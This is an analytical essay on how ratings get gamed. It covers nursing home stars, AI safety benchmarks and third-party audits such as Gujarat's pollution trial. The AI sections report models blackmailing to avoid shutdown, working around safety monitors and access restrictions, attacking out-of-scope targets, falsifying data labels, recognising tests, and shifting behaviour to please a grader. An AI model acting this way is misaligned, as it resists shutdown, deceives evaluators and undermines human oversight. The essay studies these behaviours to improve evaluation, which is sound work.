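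About one home in ten can expect a check in a given year. But according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Delays the Start of the SNF Data Validation Process Timeline*, a home is penalized in the first round only if it fails to send the records within 45 days. It then loses two percentage points of its yearly Medicare payment increase. A home that sends its records on time loses nothing, even if they prove that its assessments were wrong. The expected loss from a false entry in the earlier inequality is therefore zero, so any gain makes a false entry worthwhile.

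CMS could still use the programme to learn how often assessments in general disagree with medical records, because it uses a random sample. The schizophrenia audits can't show this because they target homes that look suspicious, so their results don't describe the typical home. Like earlier reviews of medical records, the programme will miss falls that staff never wrote down.

### Which changes have the best evidence

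A rule change should rank highly if the stars distinguished good homes from bad ones better afterwards, which is a stricter test than whether ratings changed. The random checks are too new to rank.

| Rank | Change | Best evidence in its favour | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payroll data, 2018 | Unsupported hours were about 5 percent of the total in a later audit, and staffing stars agree to some extent with inspections | The longer reporting period may explain much of the gain |
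| 2 | Reset of quality cut points, 2015 | Homes with four or five quality stars fell from about 80 to 49 percent | Stars still tracked pressure ulcers very weakly |
| 3 | Antipsychotic measure with claims, 2026 | It counts drug use that homes' assessments missed | It is new and covers one measure of fifteen |
| 4 | Half rule for cut points, 2019 | Crowding has returned more slowly than before 2015 | CMS seldom applied it |
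| 5 | Schizophrenia audits, 2023 | Few audited homes reportedly pass | The failure rate is hearsay and does not show fewer false diagnoses |
| 6 | Lowest score for missing turnover data, 2024 | Homes can no longer gain by withholding data | The case rests on incentives |
| 7 | Staffing bonus for five stars only, 2022 | Far fewer homes qualify for the extra star | Fewer bonuses need not mean more accurate ratings |

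The order of second and third place is debatable. The reset had a large and immediate effect, but homes could start moving toward the new cut points the next day. The claims-based measure has had a much smaller effect so far, but it gives CMS evidence that is outside the homes' control, and that advantage should last longer. If later studies find that it ranks homes more accurately, it belongs above the reset.

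## How AI safety test scores lose meaning

AI safety scores are much newer than nursing home stars, but researchers have already found several ways they can become worse measures of safety. A developer can train a model on cases close to the test, or test many versions and publish the best result. As models improve, they score near the maximum on old tests, so the scores no longer show much difference between them. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test than it would in ordinary use.

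### Training close to the test

In fictional dilemmas that Anthropic released in 2025, AI models from across the industry sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 percent of runs across three such tests.

Some of their training data closely resembled the tests, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In another set, a user with a dilemma asks the AI for advice. The table gives the size of each set in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

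| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with well-behaved answers | About 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with answers that also explain the AI's values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More cases of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

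The last two models look equally safe on test scores alone, but the model trained on advice did best on a separate automated audit of wider misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on that audit. The same thing seems to have happened in a product, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on test-like cases, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. It still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from those cases, though the two models differ in other ways too.

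The data sets differed in more than their similarity to the test. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, barely better than with no training. Using data that differ from the test is therefore not enough, and the reasoning in the answers seems to matter at least as much.

The drilled students in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example at least learn basic skills, but a model that has learned only not to blackmail fictional engineers protects nobody. The blackmail test was useful only as a sample of the model's general behaviour, and training on similar cases makes it a poor sample. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much.

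Developers can guard against this by writing some tests after training ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two such tests. In the first, a second AI system blocks an action as unsafe. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the block in 5 percent of runs, and Astra in none. In the second, the model meets a warning or an access restriction. GPT-5.6 Sol worked around it in 64 percent of runs, and Astra in 19 percent. Astra cannot have trained on these exact tests, so the improvement probably reflects a broader change in its behavior.

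Astra's score of zero on one safety test was a poor guide to its behavior on a fairly similar one, so it is uncertain how broadly the first result applies. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard hacking exercises with a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. In a different simulated hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs. That fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly.

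### Publishing the best of many versions

Any test result includes some luck. Suppose a developer has several versions of a model, all with a true score of 1,200, and each test comes out at 1,190 or 1,210 with equal probability. If the developer tests one version and publishes the result, the published score is 1,200 on average. If it tests two and publishes the higher score, the average rises to 1,205, and with five it rises to about 1,209, even though all the versions are equally good.

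*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by capability, not safety. Users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. The paper analysed two million of these contests and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model before choosing one to release. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it launched Llama 4 in 2025.

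The researchers submitted the same model twice, without telling the operators, to see how much luck affected its score. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

They also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but their figures don't agree. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions, and the 50-point gain requires about 27. The simulated gain therefore depends heavily on how much variation in scores the researchers assumed.

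LMArena, which runs the site, made a similar criticism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It called the assumed variation arbitrary and estimated a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to nothing as new users vote. It also said that any developer could test several versions, and that the two identical copies' scores were within the margin of error. That last point is correct, but a developer that publishes the best of many results benefits from this margin. Where four models are within 17 points of each other, an extra 11 could move a model up two or three places.

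LMArena's stronger argument is that private testing helps developers find their best model. If the versions differ in quality, some of the gain from picking the top scorer is real, and new votes remove only the part due to luck. LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the first reply from LMArena's operators missed the main problem, which was that companies could still submit dozens of versions and quietly drop the weak ones. This rewards gaming and hides how often their models do badly. Under LMArena's September 2025 policy, the leaderboard lists only generally available models, so readers still don't see the versions a company discarded.

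Private testing also gives companies more of the site's questions to train on. Singh and colleagues trained one model on data with no Chatbot Arena material and another on data that included 70 percent. On ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar questions, the share of wins was 23.5 percent for the first model and 49.9 percent for the second, which gained little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The result is still a clear case of training to a test, though it doesn't show how much a company would gain on the live site. Neither side was neutral, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

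Safety scores are open to the same selection. A developer could run a safety test on ten nearly finished versions of a model, release the one with the best result and report only that score. On a live leaderboard, new votes correct some of the luck in the chosen version's score, but the score from a single safety test stays as it is unless someone repeats the test with new questions. A nursing home has only one version to inspect, so the closest it can come to this is choosing which reporting errors to correct.

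The choice of questions can also bias a comparison. OpenAI built one of its jailbreak tests from prompts that AI attackers had devised against its earlier models, and noted that those models would naturally score worse. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally safe, and each fails on 100 of the same 1,000 prompts, independently and at random. On a test of only the old model's 100 failures, the old model would score zero and the new one about 90 percent. Astra's lead over its predecessors on such a test therefore overstates its improvement, although its own refusal rate may be accurate.

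### Saturated tests and overlap with capability

Stanford HAI reports that most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a set of five benchmarks that Kaiyom and colleagues assembled. It adds that the benchmarks may not be fine-grained enough to show meaningful differences between models.

Small differences between high scores are hard to interpret. If the score were the share of safe responses, a model at 0.90 would fail five times as often as one at 0.98, and users would notice. But a difference of one point can easily be due to chance. On a test with 400 prompts, a model that fails 3 percent of the time will score higher than one that fails 2 percent of the time in about 15 percent of comparisons.

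A test can also stop distinguishing between models long before any of them gets full marks. OpenAI thinks this is happening with HealthBench, a public test of how well and how safely models answer health questions.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
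| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI believes the original version is close to the point where the remaining differences are mostly noise. It found that gains on the Professional version, which covers clinicians' questions, predicted gains on other tests it had held back much better. These scores include a deduction for long answers, because a wordy answer has more chances to earn points. The deduction lowered GPT-5.5's score on the Professional version from 57.2 to 51.8. Without the deduction, a developer could raise its model's score by making the answers longer.

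OpenAI has retired two of its tests for prompt injection, the use of instructions hidden in a web page or file to redirect a model, because recent models scored near the maximum. On its newer test of this kind, the rate at which models resisted attacks rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. A set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan showed a larger difference between models. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5 percent against Astra and 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that would be about 0.6 and 2.1 percent per attempt, a difference that would be easy to overlook. Real attackers can try more than once, so counting repeated attempts also gives a closer measure of the actual risk.

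The latest models still score differently on tests that use private or new material. Gray Swan reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs on ordinary tasks and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. That month, 4,508 people took part in a public contest to break models' safeguards. Their success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

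AILuminate's newer jailbreak test had similar results. Stanford HAI reports that most systems scored Good or Very Good under normal use, but nearly all scored lower under attack, some by a full grade or more. MLCommons identified the systems only by number, so a buyer can't use the results to choose between them.

A safety test can produce a wide spread of scores and still mostly measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on general capability tests, and found that scores on many of the safety benchmarks rose with capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Such a benchmark can still be useful, since a more capable model may be better at recognising a dangerous request, but it adds little to what a buyer could learn from a capability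 score.

Some safety measures don't overlap in this way. In a 2024 comparison of 11 models that Stanford HAI describes, GPT-4 was the most accurate, but Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model, was the best at avoiding toxic responses. Artificial Analysis now publishes a chart of its safety index against its measure of model intelligence, so readers can judge the overlap.

Nursing home ratings were also crowded at the top. CMS responded mainly by raising the cut points, while AI developers and raters tend to replace the test. A new test can show differences between models again, but its scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its latest scores with those in earlier system cards, because its tests, policies and graders have all changed.

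### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a news summary from early December. Such a model may give the answers evaluators expect.

Most of the evidence comes from the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release, and OpenAI published the findings. At a high reasoning setting, references to being tested appeared in 41.1 percent of Astra's reasoning samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6 percent.

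In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, still concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the model so often recognised the test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of test runs and its reasoning mentions the test in half of all runs. Even if it never misbehaved in the runs where it mentioned the test, its misbehaviour rate in the others would be only 2 percent. The awareness that evaluators can see would then hide at most half of the misbehaviour. Evaluators are less certain about runs in which a model recognises the test without mentioning it, because they cannot count those runs by reading its reasoning alone.

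Recognising a test doesn't always improve the score. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. The models had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, so these test scores understated how safe the models were.

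Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Naming the test's correct purpose shifted the success rate substantially in one direction, and naming a wrong purpose shifted it in the other. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

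This result is reassuring about the six models but not about the scores. The gap varied between models, so the scores can rank them in the wrong order, as uneven inflation of ratings does with nursing homes. The direction of the gap may also vary between tests, so a rater can't correct for it with a single adjustment.

### Models that side with their grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both models behave the same way.

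Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. Working at Apollo Research and OpenAI, they took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse.
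2. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
3. They compared how often each copy broke the promise, in about 300 runs.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader is said to reward finishing | Promise broken when the grader is said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
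| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A rater who saw only the 9 percent figure might conclude that the later version was fairly honest. But the other copy of that version broke its promise in almost 90 percent of runs, even though the documents described the company's leadership as opposed to this. A model's good behaviour in a test may therefore depend on what it expects the test to reward.

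The tendency also appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. A separate experiment compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a copy trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the copy.

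These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe a model that the public has used. The documents also seem to have drawn the models' attention to honesty in general, because the earlier version broke fewer promises after reading either set. That general effect doesn't explain the 78-point difference, since both copies read about honesty.

### When the product recognises the inspection

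An AI model may learn to recognise tests and behave differently during them as a side effect of its training, without anyone at the company intending it. The developer can then report every result honestly and still publish a misleading score. In nursing homes, by contrast, managers and staff notice the inspectors and call in extra workers. Emissions-cheating software in cars detected tests automatically, but engineers had designed it to do so.

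The usual case for penalties is weaker when a developer does not know that its model behaves differently in tests. A fine can deter a nursing home manager who knows that a report is false, but it can't deter a developer from a misreport it is unaware of. It could still give the developer a reason to find out.

Researchers discovered that nursing home staffing rises during inspections because payroll records also cover the weeks without inspectors. The nearest equivalent for AI is a record of ordinary use, and OpenAI has used one to check GPT-6 Astra. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI models, kept each conversation up to the last step, and let Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue from there. A monitoring system then checked for misbehaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. It flagged 34 of Astra's continuations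 and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Astra's reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6 percent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags than Sol. Astra therefore did better on realistic work as well as on the safety tests, which is some evidence that the test scores measure a real improvement.

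The agreement is incomplete, because Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The simulation also had flaws that a model might detect. OpenAI had another model try to pick the real conversation from a pair, and the model chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time. If the simulation were perfect, that figure would be 50 percent. All the tasks came from OpenAI staff, whose requests may differ from those of a hospital or a bank.

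## Evidence on auditors and the outside checks on AI developers

OpenAI itself compared Astra's test results with ordinary use, so readers have to trust the company's account. An outside auditor could check it, but auditors have interests too, especially when the company they check can choose, pay and replace them. The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed the auditors' terms at some factories and compared their reports with independent measurements.

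### How Gujarat's factories paid for their own audits

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in air and water, and report to the state regulator. Under the rules, a firm cannot audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certificate for a false report.

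The prices suggested that many audits were incomplete. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000.

Their two-year trial covered 473 factories. About half stayed under the ordinary system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

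1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

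Late in the trial, the engineers also made surprise checks at factories under the ordinary system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 percent exceeded it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously close to the limit.

| Share of particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors | Repeat checks |
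|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The repeat checks suggest that this was false reporting rather than real improvement, because actual pollution levels did not cluster below the limit. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters for the day, which might explain some of the gap. But factories under the new system also knew the date, and their gap was much smaller.

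At factories under the ordinary system, auditors reported that about 85 percent of readings across all pollutants were within the limits, while the engineers found that 56 percent were. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the new terms applied. So the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

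### Why the trial cannot single out one reform

Average pollution, mainly water pollution, also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at factories under the new system. The size of the drop is uncertain, because a few very dirty factories under the ordinary system account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated drop shrank to 0.11.

Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because honest audits changed what factories did where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

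The trial can't show which of the four reforms mattered most, because every factory in the new system got the same package and the sample was too small to test each part alone. The last reform, accuracy pay, may have mattered, since reported pollution at these factories jumped when it began and stayed flat elsewhere. But it began at all of these factories at the same time, so another change at that time could have caused the jump.

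The four reforms may also depend on each other, so copying only one may not produce the results of all four. An auditor could accept a higher fee without doing more work if nobody repeated the measurements. Repeat checks would have less effect if lenient auditors still won more business, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the measurements. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for instance if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

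### Invented products with an Energy Star label

A label can also fail because nobody checks the claims behind it. Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-saving products, still relied largely on trust in 2010. For GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators set up four fake companies and applied for the label with invented products. They submitted 20 products and 15 won approval, according to Government Executive's *Energy Star program comes under attack* (2010).

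The Day's *GAO gets Energy Star approval for phony products* reported that one of the phony products was a gas-powered alarm clock. The agencies rejected two products and never responded about three others. Real businesses asked to buy two of the approved products because Energy Star had listed the fake companies as partners.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme with the Energy Department, replied that the fake products had harmed no consumers because they didn't exist. It also pointed to tests of products already on the market, according to Green Building Advisor. GAO's test does not show how many real manufacturers made false claims. One investigator also told Graham, in *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher*, that the team chose odder products toward the end to see whether anything would prompt questions. But a programme that approved a petrol-powered alarm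 clock would probably miss a refrigerator that used 10 percent more power than its maker claimed.

Since 2011, the EPA has required manufacturers to have their products tested in a recognised laboratory and certified by an outside body before they can use the label. The manufacturer still chooses and pays that body, as factories do in Gujarat. As safeguards, the EPA decides which bodies qualify and requires them to retest some products after certification.

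### Who checks AI developers, and who pays

AI developers choose their outside testers too. Three of the six Risk Assessment indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index concern outside checks: independent review of a company's own safety tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find flaws. The index's company survey has six questions on testing before release, but four of the nine companies did not answer the survey. Even for the five that did, much of the evidence about outside checks comes from the companies themselves.

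Outside testers have usually had brief access to a finished model, as Apollo Research did in its three days with Astra. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company instead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices using the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

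OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, including METR and Apollo. The organisations can see some internal models and training processes, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that researchers said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

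This restriction could keep assessors from learning what documents don't show. Nursing home staff told inspectors why they had added false schizophrenia diagnoses, but they might have said less if managers had been required to join the conversation first.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools that matter most for checking its safety claims. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. The lack of standards explains why the first agreements differ, but not why an employee needs approval to speak. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, called the four organisations good choices in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but agreed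 that the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. But its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no settled system exists for funding this work. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for it. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it could lose other business if its evaluators made customers wary of the technology.

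METR raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If most of that comes from donors, METR can upset a developer without risking most of its funding, but it could still lose its access to that developer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

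METR nonetheless published a review that May which found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, the reviewers objected to the small sample and wording of a staff survey. A captured auditor would be unlikely to publish such criticism, although one critical review can't show whether METR holds back elsewhere.

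Other critics distrust some evaluators because those evaluators have close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes this dispute. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly when the terms of their work changed, so the terms of an AI evaluation may matter as much as who carries it out.

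### What evaluators may publish

Even an evaluator with wide access may not be free to publish what it learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its overall conclusions about risk freely, and it had the right to tell readers that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

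Anthropic said the cuts were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. It has also argued that some safety information could help malicious actors and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. These reasons are serious, because publishing an audit could increase risk if it helped a less careful rival catch up.

Outsiders can't check the evaluators' reasoning when the evidence is kept private. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this matters more in AI than in established fields, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. An accountant who keeps a client's books private can still apply rules that everyone knows, whereas an AI evaluator has to make judgments that other experts might dispute if they saw the evidence.

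A disagreement between METR and Anthropic shows what private access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, though a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

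The public statement accurately reported Anthropic's best estimate but didn't show how close that estimate was to two, much as a star rating doesn't show how close a home is to the next cut point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement. Someone who had read only the public report could not have reached METR's conclusion with the same confidence.

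### Whether companies act on the findings

An audit can be accurate and still not lead a company to change anything. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined how companies responded when outsiders found problems. Its researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, and judged 179 of the findings to be significant risks in an identifiable company or model. For 154 of those 179, or 86 percent, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

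The researchers counted a response only if the company described a particular fix, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding that prompted it. A company that quietly fixed a flaw would count as having done nothing, so 86 percent is an upper estimate of how many findings companies ignored. The figure better measures how often outsiders can't tell whether a company acted on a finding. The researchers found a government policy response to 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one of those responses was binding.

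Gujarat's regulator could shut down a factory after a bad report, and the factories most likely to be shut down were the ones that cut their pollution. If AI developers respond to penalties similarly, better evaluations without penalties may have a limited effect on their behavior.

### What public documents can verify

Promises are hard to check from public documents alone. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House first obtained in 2023. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

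The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. This category had three indicators for each of the 16 companies, so the researchers found public evidence in only eight of 48 cases.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some of the companies don't mainly develop models, so a promise to guard model weights hardly suited them. Companies may also have good reason to keep their security methods secret. An auditor with private access would be especially useful here, because it could confirm that protections exist without publishing how they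 work.

Another weakness of the scores, shared by company grades that rely on published policies, is that they use only what companies choose to disclose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies therefore control their own scores. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfilment and require companies to report on their progress, for example after six months.

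### What laws and pledges now require

The White House obtained new pledges from AI companies in September 2026. According to Anthropic, the companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic said that month that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, so companies can largely settle those terms themselves.

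OpenAI presents its four agreements as a way of meeting the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If they do meet it, a company can satisfy the accord while deciding which employees an assessor may talk to freely.

State laws have relied more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but does not require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, signed the same year, also centres on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries now want mandatory audits.

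Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

| Rule or pledge | Who picks the auditor | What the auditor may check |
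|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 law | The developer, if it uses one | The law guarantees no access |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, if it uses one | The law guarantees no access |
| EU code of practice | The developer | The model's most serious risks, with adequate access |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The model, including its source code if needed |
| White House accord | The developer | Anthropic's summary sets no scope |

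### AI evaluation compared with the Gujarat trial

Set against the Gujarat reforms, the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators deeper access to the company but less independence from it.

| Gujarat's new system | Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | Each developer chooses its evaluators |
| Auditors got a flat fee from a central pool | No settled funding system |
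| A second team repeated 20 percent of readings without warning | Evaluators have different tasks, and outsiders cannot see much of the evidence |
| Accurate auditors earned more | No agreed measure of accuracy |
| A regulator received the reports and could close a factory | The public receives a report, sometimes with evidence removed |

Random assignment would be difficult in AI because few organisations can do the work. METR already works with both companies, while the Gujarat trial drew on more than 30 audit firms. But an outside body could choose the evaluator without a lottery, and the developer still couldn't replace it with a friendlier one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, and that seems to apply to AI companies.

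A central pool looks easier to copy. Developers could pay into a fund they do not control, which could pay evaluators regardless of their conclusions. The flat fee in Gujarat also had to cover proper measurements. For AI, that could mean paying for a lot of computing as well as staff.

Repeat checks and paying evaluators for accuracy require results that two teams can measure in the same way. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. But METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it. With evidence like this, a bonus for agreeing with a second team could reward evaluators for guessing the common opinion. Such a bonus would work better for narrow questions, such as how often a model's safeguards fail on a secret set of prompts. According to EconoTimes,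 Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

The European Commission's power to appoint its own experts comes closest to Gujarat's first reform, because the developer cannot choose or dismiss the experts. Their findings also go to a regulator that can impose fines.
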